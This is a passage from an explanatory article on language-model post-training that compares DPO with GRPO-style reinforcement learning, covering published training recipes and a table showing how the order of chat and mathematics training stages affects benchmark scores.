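*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the reverse. A language model wrote plans for an agent, and each plan received a detailed score based on how well the agent carried it out. The agent's success rate was 21% with a DPO-trained planner and 18% with a GRPO-trained one. The paper attributes the difference to the task, which is to choose the better plan, but three percentage points could also be due to chance.

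The comparisons that hold the source of the responses fixed therefore give mixed results, and the differences are mostly small. None of them changes only the form of the reward. A cleaner test would run GRPO twice on the same graded rewards, once using the scores and once using only their ranking within each group.

### How training recipes combine the two methods

Published recipes often use DPO and finish with reinforcement learning, as in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. LLM-jp-4 stops after DPO, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero applied reinforcement learning to a base model without supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

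When a pipeline uses both DPO and reinforcement learning, the kind of feedback available largely determines where each is used. DPO can use pairs that nobody has scored, as OLMo 3 does. Reinforcement learning is most attractive for mathematics and code, where a program can check new answers easily and as often as needed. Those rewards are usually pass or fail, so the use of reinforcement learning there is little evidence about the value of graded scores.

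The boundary isn't strict, since DeepSeek-R1 also used GRPO on tasks without automatic checks, as Lanchantin and colleagues note. Bhaskar and colleagues used GRPO to train a chat model with about 7,500 prompts and a reward model. Their best 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 45.6 for a version that answered without reasoning first. Most of that difference comes from the reasoning, since both versions used GRPO and the same reward model.

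The order of the stages matters as well. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on chat and mathematics in different orders, using online DPO throughout.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

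Training on chat last erased the gains in mathematics and left the model worse than when it started. Training on mathematics last kept most of those gains and also improved the chat results. This supports the common practice of putting tasks with automatic checks at the end, and it did so here with preference pairs alone. (The models trained in two stages also had more training in total, which may explain part of their improvement on chat.)
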